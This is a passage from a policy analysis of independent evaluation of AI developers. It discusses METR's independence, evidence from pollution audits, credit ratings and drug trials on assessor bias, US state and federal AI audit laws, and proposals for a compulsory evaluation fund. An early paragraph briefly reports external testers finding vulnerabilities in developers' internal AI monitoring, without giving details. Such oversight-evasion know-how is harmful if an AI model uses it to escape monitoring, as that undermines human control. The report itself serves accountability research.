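METR is also close to the companies socially. Barnes wrote that it needs to hire people who might otherwise work at the leading developers, which means competing with them on pay. Evaluators and the people they evaluate are therefore likely to know one another, and some will have worked together or will want to. A researcher who hopes to join Anthropic in two years has a reason to be tactful about the company now, even if METR takes no money from it. METR says its reports disclose any conflicts of interest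 that it could not resolve, but this policy works better for shareholdings and marriages than for hopes of a future job.

Together, these points make a fairly strong case that METR is a weak check on the developers. The developers choose whether to invite it and can remove evidence from its reports, and it softens some of its wording to improve its chances of being invited back. It can't delay a release or fine anyone. Its endorsement could even make things worse if it persuaded lawmakers that the companies were already adequately supervised.

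METR's record is better than one would expect from that case. In March, one of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI and found more. METR published summaries of both exercises. It also disclosed most of the evidence against it, including OpenAI's approval of the June summary, the missing transcripts and the reasons for the careful drafting. METR would probably have left those out if it mainly wanted to please its hosts.

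I think METR makes it harder for a developer to mislead the public about what happened, but does little to stop a developer from doing something dangerous. Its value therefore depends on how much of the evidence it can publish. Readers should believe METR when it describes what it saw, but be more careful with a conclusion if Anthropic has removed the main evidence for it.

METR can insist on good terms partly because developers that want a credible outside evaluator have few to choose from. It did not always have that advantage. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes its early evaluations as informal pilots, for which companies gave it some access and computing credits, and says METR did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access. A newer evaluator, or one that specialises in a subject the companies have not prioritised, may get access only by accepting a contract that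 lets the developer block its report.

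## What other fields have measured about who pays the assessor

There are too few uplift studies to test whether a developer's money changes what an evaluator reports. But factories, bond issuers and drug companies have paid for assessments of themselves for decades, so researchers have thousands of results to compare. The results usually favor whoever is paying. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

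### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney smoke. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but measuring everything properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

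Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. They randomly chose 233 for new rules that lasted two years, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

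1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

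Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some of the factories that had chosen their own auditors. The auditors had reported about 85% of readings there as within the legal limits, but the colleges found that only 56% were. For particulates (soot and dust), the auditors reported 7% of readings over the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

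Under the new rules, the gap between the auditors' compliance rate and the colleges' shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit if the researchers had assigned it to the factory. When Duflo and colleagues checked those firms' readings against the colleges', the difference was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant.

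Pollution also fell at the factories under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison factories, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest audit, since the regulator rarely threatened to close a factory slightly over the limit. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power over 70% of the time.

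The experiment can't show which of the four parts caused the results, because every factory under the new rules got all of them and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Paying auditors for accuracy may have mattered. When it began in the second year, their pollution readings at these factories rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But the researchers didn't randomise that change, so something else that happened at the same time may have caused the rise.

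Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take a generous fee and still invent them, and if factories choose their auditors, auditors can still win work by being known as lenient. The Gujarat results are therefore good evidence for the whole package but much weaker evidence for a central fund alone, such as the one Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose for AI in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. The results convinced the regulator to require random assignment from 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network to which all four researchers belong. Duflo and colleagues warned that the benefits could fade if the people doing the checks began to collude with the auditors.

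An Italian reform gives better evidence on whether it matters who chooses the auditor. Mayors appointed the auditors of their own towns' accounts until 2011, when Italy began assigning them at random, according to an earlier abstract of *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022). The reform reached towns at different times, so Vannutelli could compare towns that had it with towns still waiting for it. Towns with randomly assigned auditors ran better budget surpluses and repaid more debt, and they improved most where the old auditors had been most at risk of capture. The improvement was also larger when the new auditor had more expertise. That may mean a trade-off, since an outsider has less reason to please the mayor but may also know less.

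### Bond ratings and Arthur Andersen

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1970 the rating agency Moody's started charging bond issuers, the companies whose bonds it rated. Its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974, then switched too. For about four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

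Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, studied corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout this period, while S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. Before the switch, S&P's rating for a given bond was lower on average than Moody's. Afterward, S&P's ratings rose until there was no difference. The average rise was only about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved an issuer $51,000 a year in interest in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating. If S&P had become more optimistic about the economy, its ratings for other bonds should have risen too.

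The study doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P may have been too strict when investors were paying. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model as less biased than the alternatives. It points out that higher-rated bonds defaulted less often over ten years, even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. That is evidence that the agencies ranked bonds in roughly the right order, but they could have done so while rating every bond too high.

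The think tank argues more convincingly that other payers have conflicts of interest too. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020), an unpublished draft, found that an agency paid by investors tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors must hold more capital against badly rated bonds, so they, like issuers, gain from generous ratings. Charging investors instead of issuers may only replace one conflict of interest with another.

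The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is the usual example of an assessor that depended on its client. According to Koivula and Tlaie, it earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and it ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron then collapsed in one of the largest corporate failures in history. One scandal can't show how often auditors do this, but it does show that a client's other payments may matter more than the audit fee. Someone judging a contractor's uplift study should also ask what else the contractor sells to the developer.

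In 2002 Congress placed the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit oversight body and restricted what else they could sell to the companies they audited. Congress didn't require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the US financial regulator had recommended it. Companies still chose and paid their auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

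### Company-sponsored drug studies

Medicine has by far the most data, although nobody assigns sponsors to drug studies at random. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh and colleagues' 2017 review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, examined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

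Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies favoured the product on each measure, about 64% of company-sponsored studies would have favourable results and 67% would have favourable conclusions.

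Careless research doesn't explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how well the two kinds of study randomised participants, concealed the assignments, followed people up or avoided selective reporting of outcomes, and company-sponsored studies were more likely to have satisfactory blinding. But the usual quality checks mostly assess whether researchers carried out a comparison properly, so a study can pass them even if the comparison is unfair or uninformative.

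When trials compared drugs at unequal doses, the sponsor's drug usually got the higher dose, according to research cited in *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research*. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* looked at 157 trials in three leading medical journals and found that company-funded trials more often compared the new drug with a placebo or with nothing. A drug can beat a placebo and still be worse than the drug doctors already use. Companies may also publish fewer of their unfavourable results.

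Some of the gap may be innocent, because a company that pays for trials only of its most promising drugs will get more good results even if it runs and reports every trial fairly. The 1.27 therefore doesn't measure how much sponsors distort research. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They also found that conclusions matched results less often in company-sponsored studies, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies, though this figure comes from only six papers. This mismatch is harder to excuse, since picking a good drug to test doesn't explain why a conclusion goes beyond the data.

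The drug evidence also bears on studies funded jointly by companies and philanthropies, such as the Active Site trial. *Randomised trials in context* describes an analysis of 546 registered drug trials in which 85% of company-sponsored trials had a favourable outcome, compared with 50% of government-sponsored ones. Among trials with a nonprofit sponsor, 62% had a favourable outcome if no company contributed and 85% if one did, the same rate as for company-sponsored trials.

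Mixed funding looks better in a later comparison. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that, among heavily cited company-funded trials, results favoured the company's product in 92% of those funded by companies alone and 80% of those that also had other funders. Neither comparison shows that the funding caused the difference, because companies and nonprofits may jointly fund different kinds of trial from those that companies fund alone. Still, a charity's co-funding is weak evidence that a company-funded study is independent.

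Most of this evidence is about whether products work, but uplift studies test whether a product does harm. Lundh and colleagues had only four papers on harms. Across those papers, company-sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely as others to report a reassuring safety result, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93. That is consistent with sponsorship making such a result anywhere from about a third less likely to nearly three times as likely.

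### The Health Effects Institute

Doubt about whether a product is harmful can be enough to delay regulation, so the company selling it may not need a study that clears it. At a 2022 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), David Michaels, a public health professor at George Washington University, described firms that specialise in producing such doubt. He said that when the World Health Organization moved to classify diesel exhaust as a cause of cancer, engine makers hired consultants to reanalyse data from US government studies of miners, and the consultants changed the assumptions until the link with lung cancer disappeared. Michaels wrote a book attacking these firms, so he is not neutral, but he cited the Health Effects Institute as a good example of how to use industry money.

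The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, pays for research on the health effects of air pollution. By 2000 it was getting half its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and half from 28 companies that made or sold vehicles and engines. An independent board governs it, and it has separate committees for research and review. Most of what follows is the institute's own account, from its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000).

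Harvard's Six Cities study followed 8,111 American adults for 14 to 16 years and found death rates 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study of more than 550,000 people found a 17% gap between its most and least polluted cities. In 1997 the EPA used both studies to justify new limits on fine particles. Critics in industry and Congress attacked the methods, and some demanded that the researchers release their data, although participants had been promised confidentiality. Harvard and the Cancer Society asked the institute to organise a reanalysis and agreed to open their data to a team the institute would choose.

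The institute's board appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and picked a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. An advisory board of scientists and interested parties suggested questions early on. A separate panel from the institute's review committee examined the finished work. The institute published the report by Krewski, Burnett and colleagues with that panel's commentary and a response from the original researchers.

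Krewski's team first checked a sample of the original records and reran the original calculations. They found a 28% increase in deaths for the Six Cities study, compared with the original 26%, and an 18% increase for the Cancer Society study, compared with 17%. They then analysed the data in many other ways. The link between fine particles and deaths remained, but it weakened when they accounted for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, or for similarities between neighbouring cities. They concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

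This result was inconvenient for vehicle makers, who were paying half of the institute's bills, and it didn't give the EPA clear confirmation that fine particles alone were to blame. The engine makers' consultants had also reanalysed other people's data, but the companies with a stake in the answer had hired them. Krewski's team answered to a panel that neither the EPA nor the vehicle makers appointed. One success doesn't prove that the model always works, but it is encouraging that it worked when both funders had so much at stake.

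### How much carries over to uplift studies

Careful methods don't make a study neutral, and this is the finding from other fields that best applies to studies of AI misuse. A developer could run an otherwise flawless trial that compares novices using a heavily filtered model with novices using a search engine that has AI built in. It could also run a fair trial and describe the result too favorably, as OpenAI did in its 2024 study of GPT-4.

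Gujarat's repeat measurements are harder to copy in studies of AI misuse. A college could measure the same chimney ten days after the auditor did, but nobody can repeat an uplift trial so exactly, because the original participants have already learned from the task and new ones will differ from them by chance. With ten people in each group, two honestly run trials could easily disagree, so paying evaluators for agreement with a repeat trial would mostly reward luck.

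Some parts of a trial can still be checked. A second firm could regrade a random fifth of the written plans, without knowing who had used AI, for far less than the cost of a new trial. Another team could reanalyse the raw scores, as Krewski's team did with the air pollution data. That would have helped settle the statistical argument over OpenAI's 2024 study without anyone having to publish the dangerous tasks. These checks wouldn't show whether the developer had chosen an easy question.

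An AI developer's interest in the result is also harder to identify. A factory wants a low pollution reading and a bond issuer wants a high rating, but a developer may gain from either high or low uplift. Even in drug research, company funding doesn't always lead to more favourable results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that preclinical studies (done before a drug is tested in people) showed larger benefits when they had no industry sponsor. A possible reason is that a company about to spend heavily on human trials needs to know whether its drug works, whereas an academic gets more credit for a positive finding. A developer may likewise want an accurate answer when it tests a model privately, and begin to care how the answer looks only when it decides what to publish.

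Readers can't use the drug and bond studies to correct for a developer's funding by adding a fixed amount to the uplift it reports, because the effect of payment probably depends on how much judgement the assessor has to use and how much business is at stake. But the studies do justify more suspicion when a result is close to a threshold, where even a small bias could change the decision.

In Gujarat, the large number of readings just below the limit revealed the misreporting. Claude Opus 4's uplift ratio, at 90% of the highest that Anthropic considered acceptable, would fall in the same range, but a single result isn't enough to show a pattern, and Anthropic added the stronger protections anyway. If developers published every uplift ratio along with its threshold, outsiders could eventually check for the same clustering.

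Random assignment would be difficult with so few evaluators. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas only a handful of organisations could run something like the Active Site trial. Vannutelli's result on expertise is also a reason not to assign a novel weapons study to whoever comes next on a list. But an outside body could choose the evaluator on merit, which would still take the choice away from the developer.

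The Health Effects Institute's structure should work fairly well for uplift studies. Krewski's team used confidential data, and an uplift study with dangerous details needs a similar arrangement. The institute's funders, the EPA and the companies, didn't review the reanalysis before it came out, whereas two of Active Site's three funders had seats on the board that authorised publication. A pooled fund for uplift studies could also keep funders from reviewing results before publication, at almost no cost.

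The balance between the institute's funders would be harder to copy. The EPA had based its new limits on the two disputed studies, while many of the companies would have preferred weaker limits, so each side had a reason to watch for bias towards the other. When developers pool their money, there is no comparable opponent among the funders. Philanthropies could provide that check if they kept enough control over the fund, but the developers' industry body now runs the AI Safety Fund.

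Gujarat's factories also faced a regulator that could penalize them, and those that cut pollution were mostly the ones at risk of losing their power supply. AI developers, by contrast, are mostly held to thresholds they wrote themselves. The public might therefore learn more about a model from a more honest uplift study without much change in whether or how the developer releases it.

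## Compulsory audits and plans for a fund that developers must pay into

From 2028, Illinois will be able to fine large AI developers for breaking their own safety policies, and each developer will have to hire an outside auditor every year. The developer will still choose and pay the auditor, and nobody will have to test whether its models help people do harm. Some researchers want to go further and create a common fund that developers pay into and that chooses their evaluators.

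### What the Illinois auditor checks

Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but the yearly audit goes significantly further, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if they and their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later.

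Each of these companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, tests models against them and decides on protections. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with these duties, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls.

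None of this requires a new test of misuse. The framework has to describe how the company uses outside assessors, but a company could presumably write that it consults them when it sees fit. If a developer had never promised a human uplift study and never run one, the auditor might have nothing to report. Kalkar and colleagues say the Illinois audits are for "catastrophic risk assessments", which makes them sound more like tests of a model than they are.

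The audit could still catch a developer breaking its own framework. Suppose the framework promises a trial with 50 people in each group before every major release, and extra protections if the uplift ratio exceeds 2.8. If the developer tested only nine people in each group, or found a ratio of 3.1 and added no protections, the auditor should notice and the state could sue. But the auditor couldn't object that the 2.8 limit was too high.

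The law also gives developers a reason to promise less. OpenAI's commitment on outside testing is worded so loosely that it would be very hard to break. A company can also rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Much of the misuse that uplift studies examine falls outside the law. The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon counts. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the definition doesn't cover a person breaking into a network with a chatbot's help, as studied in RAND's trial for the British institute. The definition also doesn't mention mass persuasion.

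The definition also excludes information that people could find in substantially similar form without an AI model. This exclusion is sensible and resembles the internet-only control group in an uplift study. But a chatbot may help a novice mostly by explaining public information or working out why an experiment failed. A developer could argue that such help doesn't count, and it is hard to predict whether a court would agree.

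### Who chooses, pays and reads

The developer hires the auditor and may pay it, but the fee can't depend on the audit's result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must be competent, which includes having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in the safety of these models.

These rules prevent the crudest kind of bribery, but they do much less to reduce the pressure on auditors to please a developer that could hire them again. The Illinois General Assembly didn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that sells a developer other services could also audit it. For example, Deloitte graded Anthropic's weapons trials and may or may not be eligible to audit the company. Developers also don't have to change auditors after a certain number of years.

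The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the law. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact the copy to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. State officials are also entitled only to the redacted copy. However, the law exempts any unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected them to see some.

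The law gives the auditor no right to publish the report or to dispute a redaction in public. METR can publicly dispute redactions at Anthropic, so on this point the compulsory audit is weaker than the best voluntary arrangement.

A first violation can cost up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so the embarrassment of a published failure would probably matter more to it than the fine.

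Illinois will also charge each large developer a compulsory fee to cover its share of what the state spends on administering the law. The fee will pay for officials, not auditors, but a legislature could presumably charge developers for auditors in the same way.

### California, Congress and the European Union

California will certify evaluators without requiring anyone to use them. Under SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, a state agency will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs) with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that developers don't have to hire an IVO.

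A company that does hire an IVO may pay it reasonable market rates, but again the fee can't depend on the result. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and any changes to its funding, but the law doesn't require it to publish what it finds about a particular company. Companies have an incentive to hire one because, if someone sues over harm done by an AI system, it is relevant, though not conclusive, that the system went through an audit to an identified standard. Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut offers something similar in a pilot with up to five IVOs.

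The California agency has until 1 January 2028 to set its criteria, and the Illinois audits begin the same day, so the first Illinois auditors may not have a California designation. The agency must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know how the models work, but they will be advising on the standards for the people who assess their employers.

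A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The registry must open by 1 January 2029. Kalkar and colleagues write that auditors will have to register, but the bill summary on CalMatters describes a registry "allowing" them to. If registration is optional, a lenient auditor can stay off the registry.

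Jay Obernolte has introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Large developers would be audited yearly on whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. According to BillTrack50's summary, licensed IVOs would also assess whether very large developers' frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues say that these assessments would take place every six months and that the Commerce Department would license the IVOs.

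The second duty would fill the largest gap in the Illinois law. An auditor who checks compliance has to accept a developer's limit of 2.8, but an assessor who checks adequacy can ask whether it is safe. The duty would not guarantee a new uplift trial, though an assessor might reasonably say that the existing evidence was too weak to support the limit.

The federal bill would also require audits of some companies that Illinois would miss, such as start-ups that spend heavily on a dangerous model before they have much revenue. A developer would count as large if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The top tier would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

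An earlier federal draft, from June, would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This would have stopped developers from suing evaluators over unwelcome findings, but it would also have protected careless evaluators. Industry complained about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

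If Congress passes an audit law, Illinois may let developers follow it instead of the state's own rules, provided the federal audits are at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

The European Union has a Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with its AI Act. Koivula and Tlaie note that the Code requires independent assessments in certain scenarios. It therefore goes further than California, where a developer can avoid outside assessment altogether.

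### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Kalkar and colleagues see the accord as endorsing self-regulation, in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators, and worry that it will weaken the idea of independent verification.

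The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI linked its agreements with four outside evaluators to the commitments it made there. But a company that disliked its auditor's findings could drop the auditor and face only criticism. If the companies persuaded Congress that the accord had made a law unnecessary, the public could get less outside scrutiny than it would have had without the accord.

### How deep an audit can go

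Two auditors could both report that a developer had followed its policy, even if one had read the raw data and the other had relied only on the company's account. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell such audits apart.

Auditors at the lower levels rely more on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. At level 3 they take even less for granted, and at level 4 they could rule out any material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and say that levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

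In an audit of an uplift study, a level 1 auditor might read the developer's report and check that its conclusions followed from the scores. A level 2 auditor might also see the grading rubric and ask about trials the company never published. A level 4 auditor would have the much harder task of becoming confident that the company was not hiding any unfavourable trials.

The access that Illinois guarantees could support something close to level 2, since the auditor sees unredacted material and examines the company's internal controls. But Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a company against industry best practice as well as the law and the company's own policies. They also want a finding to expire as soon as its main assumptions stop being true. A finding in Illinois could be almost a year old before the next audit, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

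### How a common fund would work

Developers can choose their own auditors under all current US state rules, but a common fund would take that choice away.

Koivula and Tlaie suggested in 2025 that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated that this would come to between $10 million and $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay for a financial audit. The fund would select and pay the assessors, who would have to rotate so that none worked with one company for too long. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

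Their plan relies on the companies agreeing to it. They proposed that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, start the fund, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund, and that an independent nonprofit then run it. They cited the Meridian Institute's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent. This precedent is awkward for a voluntary fund because the Forum took over the money itself once Meridian decided to close.

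Kalkar and colleagues want a law requiring developers to pay. One body would decide who is qualified, and another would handle the money. Their system would work roughly as follows.

1. Legislators decide which AI systems need an outside evaluation and require the companies to pay a fee in advance.
2. A designation body decides which evaluators are qualified, and for what. Permission to assess an AI tutor wouldn't extend to cyberattacks. This body never carries out evaluations itself.
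3. A separately governed administrator collects the fees. Neither developers nor evaluators have any part in running it, and a publicly accountable body approves its budget.
4. Qualified evaluators bid for each job with a plan that states the question, the methods and the evidence they need. The administrator compares prices only among bids that are technically good enough. A developer can object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but can't pick a replacement.
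5. The evaluator does the work, and an arbitrator settles disputes over access. If the developer withholds something essential, the evaluator can report that there wasn't enough evidence, so that hiding information doesn't earn a pass.
6. The administrator pays at agreed milestones, such as the end of data collection, whatever the result.

As with preregistration, the evaluator would have to record the plan in the fourth step before testing begins, and explain any later change.

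Kalkar and colleagues would also set aside a protected reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. This may be the most useful part of the scheme for uplift studies, because almost nobody has an incentive to pay for a second trial of something a developer has already tested, even if the first trial was too small to be conclusive.

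| Arrangement | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Who may read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | The developer | The developer | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions |
| California's SB 813 | A company that wants an assessment | That company | The law doesn't say |
| White House accord | The company | The company | No outsider has an enforceable right |
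| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | The fund | Developers, by agreement | Not specified |
| Kalkar and colleagues' fund | The administrator | Developers, by law | The developer and the designation body in full; regulators and courts if they need to act; the public gets the overall result and its limits |

### The precedents

Kalkar and colleagues base their compulsory fee partly on American accounting. Public companies and stockbroking firms must fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work, and a company that doesn't pay faces legal action. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal financial regulator, oversees the board's finances. This is good evidence that a government can make an industry pay for its own oversight. But the fee funds only the inspection of auditors, and companies still hire their own auditors.

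Their example from medicine has a similar limit. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials. The agency decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell, but the company designs and pays for the trials. Copying this for AI would give the public a well-funded reviewer of the uplift studies that developers run on their own models. That would be an improvement, but developers could still choose an easy comparison.

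Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, has a power that comes closer to what an uplift study needs. It can order an independent expert, called a "skilled person", to review a firm. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the expert, and the firm pays in both cases. An AI regulator with this power could respond to a worrying but inconclusive result by appointing a team to run a larger trial at the developer's expense, without needing a fund. The weak point would be cases where the regulator let the developer appoint the team.

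None of these three precedents combines a common fund with independent selection of the person who does the original work. The Gujarat experiment combined the two, and the Health Effects Institute does so for research on air pollution, but neither has had to keep up with a product that changes every few months.

Kalkar and colleagues also cite Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions. Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into a trust and can't take the money back. This protected the board's budget for those years, but the board depends on Meta for more money after that. An AI fund built on voluntary gifts would have the same problem.

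### What the fund might cost

Suppose three developers have annual revenues of $50 billion, $45 billion and $5 billion, and a law requires them to pay a total of $50 million into a fund in proportion to revenue. They would pay $25 million, $22.5 million and $2.5 million, or 0.05% of revenue each. If they split the cost equally instead, each would pay about $16.7 million, which is 0.03% of the largest company's revenue and 0.33% of the smallest's.

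$50 million would pay for 26 trials like Active Site's, at $1.9 million each, if the fund spent money on nothing else. If the administrator reserved a fifth of it for repeat tests, that would cover five such trials. Money is therefore not a serious obstacle for companies of this size.

In this example, the two largest companies supply 95% of the money. If they could withdraw, the administrator would have to keep them happy, and the fund would not be independent in practice. A legal duty to pay prevents them from threatening to withdraw, although they could still lobby legislators to lower the rate.

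The amount a company owes also depends on whether the levy is based on revenue or capital spending. Koivula and Tlaie use capital spending. If the smallest company in the example spent $20 billion on AI data centres, it would owe $10 million under their formula, four times as much as under a levy on revenue. Their formula suits the problem better in one respect, because a company can build a dangerous model long before it earns much from it. But accountants would have to decide how much of each data centre counts as AI development, and companies would have an incentive to argue for a smaller share.

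A fee based on revenue also collects very little from a developer that gives its model away, though someone still has to pay for testing that model. Adjusting fees for the expected workload, which Kalkar and colleagues propose alongside a sliding scale, would help.

### The burden on small companies

Fixed costs are the strongest reason to worry about small developers. A thorough audit that cost $2 million would take 0.4% of a company's revenue if it earned $500 million, but only 0.004% if it earned $50 billion. Under the Illinois law, each company pays for its own audit, so the smallest companies covered would spend the largest share of their revenue. A common fund with proportional fees would be much fairer to them, so this objection applies more to the existing law than to the proposal.

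Exempting small companies altogether is riskier for AI misuse than for most other subjects. A bank with few customers can do only limited damage, but a chatbot with few subscribers could help someone write a weapons plan, and one plan can be enough to cause serious harm. Legislators could exempt small companies from the fee but still require tests of any models that are capable enough.

### Too few evaluators and immature methods

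A shortage of qualified evaluators would limit whom a fund could hire. Kalkar and colleagues describe the supply as small and say it overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. If four organisations could run a weapons trial and two had worked for the developer, the administrator would have only two left to choose from. Strict rules on conflicts of interest would make the shortage worse. For example, SecureBio helped create some of Anthropic's tests, so a strict administrator might exclude one of the most knowledgeable reviewers available.

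Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the fund on training and on grants for new evaluators. That should help within a few years, but not by January 2028. If a legislature required audits before there were enough competent auditors, it would probably get a lot of reports from consulting firms new to the subject.

The methods are also immature. Kalkar and colleagues point out that no institutions yet exist to certify evaluators or validate their tests. They propose starting with requirements that evaluators can already meet, adding others as the methods improve, and making evaluators disclose when no reliable method exists. This is sensible advice for uplift studies, because a law that demanded a pass or fail from a trial with ten people in each group would make a random result look official.

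Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between models from the leading developers, so an assessment every six months would cover roughly every third model. Holding up every release for a trial as long as Active Site's would slow the industry considerably. A fund could instead pay for occasional large trials and use quicker tests in between, as Righetti proposes, but somebody would need the power to act if a bad result came after a model was already in use.

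Kalkar and colleagues would leave that decision to regulators and courts and treat an evaluator's findings only as evidence. They report that a draft bill from Anthropic would have the government step in only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". Few uplift studies could show that, because a trial can test whether a model helps people write better plans, but not whether anyone is about to carry one out. If Congress adopted that standard, the government might not step in even after an excellent trial with an alarming result.

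### Secrets

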